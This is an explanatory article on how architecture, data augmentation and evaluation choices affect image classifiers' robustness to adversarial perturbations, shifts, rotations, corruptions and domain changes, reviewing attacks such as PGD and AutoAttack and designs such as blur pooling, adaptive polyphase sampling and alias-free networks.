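# How network architecture, data augmentation and coverage objectives affect robustness to small input changes

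## What is a small input change, and how is robustness to it measured?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Researchers usually test it on image classifiers, which take a grid of pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. If someone shifts a photograph of a dog sideways by one pixel, blurs it slightly or alters every pixel by an amount too small to see, people still call it a dog, but neural networks, which learn to assign labels from examples, often change their answer.

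Some researchers try to prevent this by changing the network's architecture, others by changing the images it learns from or the quantity that training optimises. Their results are hard to compare because "robust" has several definitions, and a network can score near 100% under one and zero under another.

Most of the experiments use a few public image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 is a version with 100 classes. ImageNet is much larger and has photographs in 1,000 classes.

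### The parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional network applies the same learned filters at every position of an image. Each filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

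Stride is the step from one position to the next. With a stride of 2, the layer keeps every second position in each direction. Pooling replaces each small patch of a feature map with one number, its maximum or its mean. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every input, so its output depends on where in the image a feature sits. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

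*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) attacks a CIFAR-10 network whose layers follow the usual order: two layers of 64 filters, pooling over 2 × 2 patches, two layers of 128 filters, pooling again, two fully connected layers of 256 units, and a softmax over ten classes. Many newer designs put global average pooling near the end, which reduces each feature map to its mean.

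An operation $G$ is shift-invariant if replacing an image $x$ with a shifted copy $x_s$ leaves the output the same, so that $G(x_s)=G(x)$. It is shift-equivariant if the output shifts along with the input, so that $G(x_s)=(G(x))_s$. The same definitions apply to rotation or any other transformation. Convolution with a stride of 1 is equivariant, apart from effects at the image border, and taking the mean of the whole feature map then discards position, which gives invariance. A stride greater than 1 breaks both properties, because a one-pixel shift changes which pixels land on the grid that the layer keeps. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, cite a measurement by Azulay and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed a network's output with a probability of 30%.

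### Five kinds of change

The literature tests networks against changes of five kinds.

- Norm-bounded adversarial perturbations. An attacker adds a number to each pixel, picks the numbers so as to cause a mistake, and keeps their overall size below a limit $\varepsilon$.
- Shifts and affine distortions. These move the image content without repainting it: translation, rotation, scaling and shear.
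- Common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Nobody chooses them to hurt a particular network.
- New viewpoints. The camera moves around the object. Unlike a rotation of the flat picture, this can bring into view surfaces that the first picture did not contain.
- New domains. A network that learned from photographs meets paintings or pencil sketches. In pixel terms this change is not small at all, but the correct label is still the same, and papers on robustness often include it.

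The size of a change is commonly measured in three ways, which Carlini and Wagner explain for pixel values from 0 to 1. The $L_0$ distance is the number of altered pixels. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, so an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The set of permitted changes is called the threat model. A robustness figure can't be interpreted without its threat model, so the public leaderboard RobustBench keeps a separate list for each. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the list for CIFAR-10 at $L_\infty$ 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 at $L_2$ 0.5, 38 for CIFAR-100 at $L_\infty$ 8/255 and 30 for ImageNet at $L_\infty$ 4/255.

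None of these distances matches human perception, and the mismatch is worst for small shifts. Suppose a 32 × 32 greyscale image, with its left half black (0) and its right half white (1), is shifted one pixel to the right. One column of 32 pixels turns from white to black. The $L_\infty$ distance between the original and shifted images is 1, the largest value possible and about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. The $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.7$, more than eleven times the usual 0.5. Yet a person would struggle to tell the images apart. Chaman and Dokmanić note more generally that imperceptible shifts can be large in pixel norm. A guarantee for every image within 8/255 of the original therefore does not cover a one-pixel shift.

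### Worst case and average case

Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $(x,y)$ be a test image with its true label. Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of test images that no permitted perturbation can spoil:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

For common corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed an average over a set $C$ of corruption functions:

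$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

(They also wrote down a worst-case formula, with the minimum over $\delta$ outside the probability. Read literally, that allows the attacker one perturbation for the whole test set. Attacks in practice tailor a new one to each image, which is harder to withstand and is what the formula above describes.)

A toy classifier shows how far apart the two numbers can be. It takes images of 10,000 grey pixels, with values between 0.1 and 0.9, and computes a weighted sum of the pixels in which half the weights are +1 and half are −1. It answers "A" if the sum is positive and "B" if it is negative. Suppose every A image scores +50 and every B image scores −50, so clean accuracy is 100%.

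If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.1, with a separate coin toss for each pixel, the 10,000 changes mostly cancel. Their effect on the score has a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=10$, so a mistake requires the score to move five standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in ten million. Weaker noise causes even fewer mistakes, so the average accuracy over five noise levels from 0.02 to 0.1 is almost exactly 100%.

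An attacker limited to 0.01 per pixel, a tenth of the strongest noise, chooses the direction of each change instead of leaving it to chance. For an A image, the attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each pixel that has a negative one. Every change lowers the score, which falls by $0.01\times 10{,}000=100$, from +50 to −50. The opposite changes make the classifier get every B image wrong too, so worst-case accuracy at $L_\infty$ 0.01 is zero.

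Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy presented this arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and argued that real networks behave linearly enough for it to apply. One of their control experiments supports the argument. An ordinary MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples at $L_\infty$ 0.25. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

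### Attacks

Researchers can calculate the worst perturbation directly for a linear classifier, but they can't check every $\delta$ for a deep network, so they search for a harmful one. The three standard searches are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which is how the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

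The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss $L$:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

It is cheap and crude. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ it still gave one CIFAR-10 network an error rate of 87.15%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size $\alpha$ and, after each one, moves the image back to the nearest point inside the permitted set, an operation written $\Pi$:

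$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack and also used it during training, a method called adversarial training. They measured robustness by the expected worst-case loss, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,y)]$, and used PGD to approximate the maximum inside the brackets. To test this approximation, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

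The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the question round and looks for the smallest change that works. For a chosen wrong class $t$ it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $\kappa$ sets how confident the mistake must be. The term $g$ stays positive as long as some other class outscores $t$. A binary search finds the smallest useful weight $c$. The attack reports a distance, so it can compare networks without anyone fixing $\varepsilon$ beforehand. Carlini and Wagner aimed it at defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on 100% of the images.

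That episode points to a bias in nearly every published robustness figure. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better search might have found it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and any error from using a weak attack overstates the model's robustness.

### Gradient masking

The error can be very large when a defence causes gradient masking, which means that it spoils the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. It may randomise the image or the network, so that the gradient from one random draw is misleading. Or it may chain so many computations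 together that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large. Of nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other in part.

Their tools were simple. For a step without a derivative, they ran the real step on the way forward and put a smooth stand-in in its place when computing the gradient; if the step only cleans up the image, the stand-in can be "change nothing". For randomised defences they averaged the gradient over many draws. They also listed symptoms that should make a reader suspicious of a defence:

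- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, beats a white-box attack;
- an attack with no size limit still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss;
- a larger $\varepsilon$ does not help the attacker.

Large logits alone can also cause masking by accident. The terms in the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, shrink as the probability of the correct class nears 1. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no decisions, but it makes the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0 and the gradient to exactly 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing its logits by a constant, which made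 PGD work again.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step, halve it when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss that divides the correct class's lead over its strongest rival by a gap between high-ranking logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

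Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models that have no random components. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the CIFAR-10 models, all at an $L_\infty$ limit of about 0.031.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD variant, cross-entropy | Square Attack | All of AutoAttack | Reported by its authors |
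|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

For the adversarially trained model in the top row, the choice of attack hardly matters. The model in the last row looks almost invulnerable to one strong gradient attack but has no robustness. In the lower three rows, the gradient-free attack beats the gradient-based one, which is one of the symptoms listed above. Xiao's network is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only the largest activations and sets the others to zero, so the output jumps as the input changes.

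A fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence after studying how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks their inventors considered adaptive. Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke an older defence, without adjusting it for the new one. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the failed ones. They included the whole defence in the gradient computation, identified the component the defence mainly relied on, and used a loss that rises only when the attack is closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues insist that this work cannot be automated, which is largely compatible with Croce and Hein's view of AutoAttack as a minimum test. In *AutoAdvExBench*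 (2025), an early attempt at automation, an AI agent attacked published defences. It broke 18 of 24 textbook-style exercises but only 9 of 51 defences in researchers' own code, though these results are for the language models of early 2025 and probably do not describe today's.

AutoAttack is still a common way to measure robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it because its settings are fixed and its attacks diverse. PGD alone still overestimates robustness. Among eleven ImageNet classifiers at $L_\infty$ 4/255 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy under 100-step PGD is 2.3 to 6.0 points higher than under AutoAttack. A gap of that size can change how models rank, but it is far smaller than the accuracy collapses of 2020, and a paper that reports only PGD on an adversarially trained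 model usually gives a roughly correct figure.

### The standard test sets

Researchers have to make adversarial examples separately for each network, but they can share a fixed set of altered images for the other four kinds of change.

affNIST covers affine distortion. It consists of MNIST digits on a 40 × 40 canvas, each with a small random affine transformation. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, followed the usual procedure: train on MNIST digits at the 40 × 40 size, then test on affNIST. They also made a CIFAR-10 counterpart, moving each test image by 10% to 25% of its width or height, rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way and stretching or shrinking it by up to 20%. These distortions are plainly visible, unlike a shift by a pixel.

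The classic dataset for viewpoint changes is smallNORB, which contains photographs of 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. It shows each toy from 18 directions, at nine camera heights and under six lighting conditions. Half the toys are for training and half for testing, with 24,300 stereo pairs in each half. Every image is labelled with its camera angles, so experimenters can withhold some angles from training and test only on those. Researchers use smallNORB and affNIST mainly to study capsule networks, a design meant to represent an object's position and orientation explicitly.

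ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, is the main test for common corruptions. It applies 15 of them to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, glass, motion, zoom), four weather or lighting effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital ones (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Networks may train on other distortions, but the rules discourage training on these. Since fog is harder than a change in brightness, the score divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$,

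$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values in per cent. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a much later network, scored 76.7. Its error on clean images was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of only 55%, so it had improved far more on clean images than on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version that first subtracts each network's clean error. By that measure the step from AlexNet to ResNet had brought no gain in robustness at all.

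A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of correctness. Each of its sequences shows an image changing in tiny steps over more than 30 frames, for example by sliding one pixel at a time or by tilting the viewpoint slightly. The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the predicted label changes.

CIFAR-10-C applies corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, as ImageNet-C does to ImageNet images. A July 2026 survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, treats both as standard benchmarks, but their scores are not always comparable across papers. The survey lists 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, while *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) uses 19, adding speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) computes mCE with a ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet as the baseline, so its figures are on a different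 scale. Other papers report plain average accuracy, without dividing by a baseline's errors. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), Siedel, Gupta and colleagues report that a network trained with strong augmentation scored 96.6% on clean CIFAR-10 and averaged 87.1% across 19 corruptions. Plain accuracy is easier to read, but it lets the hardest corruptions dominate the differences between networks.

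PACS (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch) tests how well a network classifies images from a domain it was not trained on. It has 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *CrossFlowDG* (2026) describes the usual protocol, in which a network trains on three domains and is tested on the fourth, and the final score is the mean over the four possible choices. *PAPT++* (2026) uses a harder version with one training domain and three test domains. In baseline figures from 2021, reprinted in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), ordinary training reached 97.2% on held-out photographs but 79.3% on held-out sketches, with an average of 85.5% over the four domains. Photographs are easier partly because these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which also consists of photographs. Of twelve methods in the same comparison designed to improve on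 ordinary training, two beat its average, both by less than a point.

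## Can the architecture make a network indifferent to shifts and rotations?

A convolutional network that kept every position and ended in global average pooling would be shift-invariant, apart from effects at the image border. Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s was a forerunner of today's convolutional networks, wrote that shifting a pattern did not affect the final response at all. Almost every network in use, however, subsamples, which means it keeps only some positions. Subsampling saves memory and computation and lets later filters cover more of the image, but it breaks the invariance.

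### Subsampling and aliasing

In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) gives the example of an eight-pixel row, 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1. Max-pooling in pairs turns it into 0,1,0,1. If the row is first shifted by one pixel, with the pixel that falls off one end reappearing at the other, the same pooling gives 1,1,1,1. The average doubles from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling can't remove the difference.

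Max-pooling consists of two operations. The first is shift-equivariant and takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, with a stride of 1. For the input 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1, it yields 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 (the last value wraps round to the start). The second keeps every other value, which gives 0,1,0,1 when it starts from the first value and 1,1,1,1 when it starts from the second. Shifting the input by one pixel therefore changes the output from one of these sequences to the other.

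By the sampling theorem, values can be safely discarded only if the remaining, regularly spaced samples have a frequency at least twice the highest frequency in the signal (roughly two samples per cycle). If the signal has finer detail than that, the samples show a coarser pattern that isn't in the signal. This effect, called aliasing, is why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. For example, fine stripes 0,1,0,1,0,1 sampled at every second pixel become solid black or solid white, depending on where the sampling starts.

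Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, applied the theorem to convolutional networks. If a feature map meets the theorem's condition before subsampling, the sum over the kept positions is a fixed fraction of the sum over all positions, so a shift does not change it. Otherwise, exact invariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the network's total subsampling factor. In InceptionResNetV2, a large network, that factor is 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600.

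They then measured the effect on six pretrained ImageNet networks and 1,000 random images. In one protocol, they cut a random square from the photograph, scaled it to the network's input size and moved the square by one pixel diagonally. In another, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it at random on a black 224 × 224 canvas and moved it by one pixel. One variant filled in the black area, and another enlarged the photograph by one pixel instead of moving it. For VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the first protocol changed the top label on 5% to 14% of images and the second on 11% to 29%. The often-quoted 30% is therefore the top of a wide range. But they did not search for a harmful shift, as an attacker would.

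A small picture on a black canvas looks unlike most of ImageNet, and Azulay and Weiss found that shifts change the label more often for atypical images. They scored each test image by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. For images with close neighbours, such as a dog's face in the centre of the frame, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label, but the probability of a change approached 30% for the least typical images, even with ordinary crops.

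### Blurring before subsampling

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur the signal before subsampling it. Designers had long treated average pooling, which blurs, as an alternative to max-pooling, which usually gave better accuracy. Zhang combined the two by blurring after taking the maximum and before subsampling. In the example, applying a filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ to 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1 changes the two possible outputs to 0.5,1,0.5,1 and 0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75. They still differ, but both now average 0.75. For a strided convolution, the same method computes the convolution at stride 1, applies the ReLU, blurs the result, then subsamples it.

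Zhang measured consistency, the probability that a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted versions of an image. On ImageNet, the blur raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. It also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was surprising because blurring discards information. Consistency improved more on CIFAR-10, where the widest filter raised it from 88.1% to 98.1% for a VGG network trained without shifted images. Without the blur, the network reached 96.6% when trained with shifted images. The widest filter added about 12% to the running time.

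None of this guarantees shift invariance, because the next layer applies a ReLU. Suppose that layer subtracts 0.8 and sets negative results to zero. The first output becomes 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and the second becomes all zeros, so the averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss raised this objection with a similar example and then tested Zhang's networks. With small pictures on a canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. With ordinary crops, the blurred networks were stable on typical images but changed their answer up to 20% of the time on atypical ones.

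Removing subsampling gives full invariance. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and it matched the accuracy of its counterpart with subsampling, about 80%. This approach requires too much computation for larger images.

### Choosing the grid by its content

Chaman and Dokmanić still subsample, but they change how the retained values are chosen. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), computes every subsampled version and keeps the one with the largest norm. In the example, the candidates are 0,1,0,1, with an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt 2$, and 1,1,1,1, with a norm of 2, so APS picks 1,1,1,1 whether or not the row has shifted. An image subsampled with a stride of 2 has four candidates, and shifting the image only reorders them and shifts their contents. The maps selected from the original and shifted images are therefore identical up to a shift, and they remain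 so after a ReLU.

The guarantee holds even before training, and it covers circular shifts by whole pixels, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. It can fail only when norms tie exactly, which affected at most ten of 50,000 images. On ImageNet, APS raised ResNet-18's consistency from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The widest blur reached 87.9% consistency. These networks trained without shifted images, which lowers the baseline. APS also kept consistency at 100% on unfamiliar input, CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, where consistency fell to 89.2% with blurring and 84.9% with training on shifted images.

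APS does not reduce aliasing. It only ensures that the same aliased values come out after whole-pixel shifts. This does not help with a half-pixel shift, which changes the pixel values themselves.

### Alias-free networks

Cameras rarely move by a whole number of pixels. To cover fractional shifts, *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) removes every source of aliasing, which includes replacing the ReLU activation with a polynomial. A ReLU's sharp corner can create arbitrarily high frequencies, and no finite grid can represent them all. A polynomial raises frequencies only by a limited factor. For example, squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, since $\cos^2\omega t=\tfrac12(1+\cos 2\omega t)$.

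Their alias-free network, AFC, therefore replaces each activation with four steps. It resamples the feature map onto a finer grid, applies a quadratic $a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2$ with learned coefficients, removes the frequencies that the original grid can't represent, and returns to that grid. Before each subsampling step, it uses a Fourier transform to remove high frequencies completely, whereas Zhang only damped them. It rescales each layer as a whole, because the usual pixel-by-pixel normalisation also causes aliasing.

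The table compares three versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, on ImageNet with circular shifts. The worst-case column shows the share of images that the network labels correctly at every position on a half-pixel grid. All figures except the hours are percentages.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy | Training hours |
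|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 73.7 | 84 |
| APS | 82.1 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 79.7 | 93 |
| AFC | 81.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 418 |

AFC's guarantee covers circular shifts of any size, provided ideal interpolation produces the fractional ones. AFC lowers accuracy by about one point, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the new normalisation. Training takes five times as long, and classifying an image takes 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4, though they think specialised code could narrow the gap in speed. If only whole-pixel invariance is needed, APS needs far less computing time.

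### Shifts at the border

All these guarantees assume that the image wraps round, which most photographs don't. Circular shifts do describe what happens when a 360-degree camera turns, or when an object moves against a uniform background, as in a retinal scan. When an ordinary camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. The resulting differences start at the border and spread inwards with each layer. With ordinary zero padding and shifted crops, Chaman and Dokmanić's CIFAR-10 networks were 92.5% to 95.2% consistent, against 88.9% to 91.4% for the unmodified ones. No design can guarantee invariance to every such shift, because a large one can push the object out of the frame.

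Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested shifts of this kind on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible. They moved a 224 × 224 window within a 256 × 256 image and checked whether the label stayed the same under every one-pixel move. They also used the network's internal description of the image to find the most similar of 1,300 other photographs of the same class, and checked whether the match stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of images that passed.

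| Network | Same label | Same nearest photograph |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| AFC | 97.3 | 89.8 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 98.7 | 94.7 |

OpenCLIP learned from two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 is a large model that learned without labels. Neither is steadier than ConvNeXt-L, which trained on ImageNet alone, so scale has not solved the problem. The paper's main result, that one pixel changes the representation of about 40% of images, comes from the right-hand column. That test is severe because all the candidates show the same kind of object, so a tiny numerical difference can change which one is nearest. Labels changed far less often. AFC, designed for circular shifts, also does best here among the networks without crop selection.

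Crop selection is Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, and it resembles APS applied to the input. A fixed formula scores every 140 × 140 crop of the picture from its own pixels, and only the top-scoring crop goes to the network. After a small shift nearly all the same crops are still available, so the winner is usually the same one. If the winner is equally likely to lie anywhere in an $n\times n$ image, then for $k\times k$ crops and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels the answer is safe with a probability of at least

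$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

This is 91% for a one-pixel shift of a 224-pixel image, but only 42% for a nine-pixel shift. The formula doesn't need to be good at finding objects, and one version uses a random filter. The method needs no retraining, though DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7% with the random-filter version.

### Rotations

An ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that responds to a horizontal edge gives little or no response to a vertical one, so the network has to learn a second filter for vertical edges. In 2016, Taco Cohen and Max Welling proposed group-equivariant convolution, which applies each learned filter in several orientations and keeps track of which orientation produced each response.

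Applying a filter at four rotations (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and taking the maximum response gives invariance to those rotations. For example, a 2 × 2 filter with +1, +1 in the top row and −1, −1 in the bottom row can be turned clockwise to give four filters, which respond to brightness at the top, right, bottom and left. On a patch with 1, 1 above 0, 0, their responses are 2, 0, −2, 0. If the patch is turned clockwise by 90 degrees, its right column is bright and the responses become 0, 2, 0, −2. These are the same four numbers moved along by one place, so the maximum is still 2.

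In general, the first layer computes a feature map for every rotation $R$ of the filter $\psi$:

$$h(x,R)=\sum_y f(y)\,\psi\big(R^{-1}(y-x)\big).$$

If the image $f$ turns by $Q$, the new output at $(x,R)$ equals the old output at $(Q^{-1}x,\,Q^{-1}R)$, so each map turns with the image and the four maps swap places in a cycle.

Filters in the next layer span all four maps, with a separate spatial pattern for each. To rotate such a filter, the network rotates every pattern and moves it to the next map in the cycle. Later layers can therefore use relative orientation. For example, a top edge beside a right edge forms a corner, and the network can detect that corner in all four orientations with one set of weights. The network pools over positions and orientations only at the end. Taking the maximum over orientations straight after the first layer would also give invariance, but it would discard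 each edge's orientation, so the network could no longer distinguish a corner from a pair of parallel lines.

The guarantee is exact for quarter turns, because they map the pixel grid onto itself. A turn of 30 degrees does not, so it requires interpolation and the guarantee holds only approximately. Subsampling can also break the guarantee. In a row of eight pixels, a stride of 2 keeps pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, but after a half turn those positions hold pixels 8, 6, 4 and 2. In a row of nine, the stride keeps the same pixels before and after the turn. The network also needs more computation, because every filter now produces four maps.

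Full invariance can also discard useful information. A classifier that ignores half turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9. Azulay and Weiss point out that people hold cameras upright and centre their subjects, so a network that must treat every position alike may lose accuracy on photographs. Capsule networks use a different method to pursue equivariance.

### Learning invariance from data

A network may not need built-in invariance if training can supply it. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested this with large displacements. They trained seven convolutional networks to recognise 50-pixel-wide objects at one spot near the left edge of a 224 × 224 black canvas, then tested them with the same objects elsewhere on the canvas. Most networks that started from random weights failed away from the trained spot, though DenseNet-121 did not.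 AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than chance. Networks first trained on ImageNet did better in every case, although ImageNet's photographs look nothing like the test objects.

Biscione and Bowers suspected that the random crops in ImageNet training were responsible. They pretrained networks on simple objects scattered over the whole canvas, then trained them on new objects at a single position. In most combinations, the networks recognised the new objects at other positions far above chance. But pretraining on very simple objects did not carry over to complex ones, and later training could undo the effect. One set of networks learned to recognise rendered 3D objects at all positions with at least 95% accuracy, but further training on the same objects at one position reduced their accuracy over the whole canvas to 79.6%.

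These results are compatible with those of Azulay and Weiss, because a network can recognise an object on the other side of the canvas most of the time and still change its label at scattered single-pixel steps. In both studies, networks learned only partial invariance. Ordinary training puts little pressure on them to learn more, because it rewards correct labels but does not directly reward consistent ones. When Zhang let training adjust the five-value blur filter instead of keeping it fixed, consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

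### Transformers and vision-language models

Many newer vision systems are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a vector called a token. Attention layers update each token with a weighted average over all the tokens. Cutting the image into 16 × 16 patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every token. Most designs add a code for each patch's absolute position, which also breaks equivariance.

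Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, applied the alias-free approach to vision transformers. They started from XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of tokens. Comparing two channels means summing their product over all positions, and a shift does not change that sum. They replaced the remaining parts with filtered versions and removed the position encodings. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 81.8%, while consistency under half-pixel circular shifts rose from 89.8% to 99.4%. Consistency stayed below 100% because they kept a conventional activation function, since polynomial ones reduced this network's accuracy too much. Under the worst whole-pixel circular shift of up to six pixels each way, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 70.9% and the alias-free model's to 81.3%. The alias-free model was also the most robust to shifted crops, and the plain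 vision transformer was the least. Training the alias-free model took 487 hours instead of 69.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, with wrap-around, and asked questions with short fixed answers. On 560 images, a given shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, and 19% of images had at least one shift that changed it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 7% and 17%. Rotations of 30 degrees either way changed the answer on 15% of images for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini, though a rotation can legitimately change some answers, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Stable answers were much more likely to be correct, which fits the earlier finding that predictions are steadier on typical images. Both models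 are now old, and these rates may not hold for current systems.

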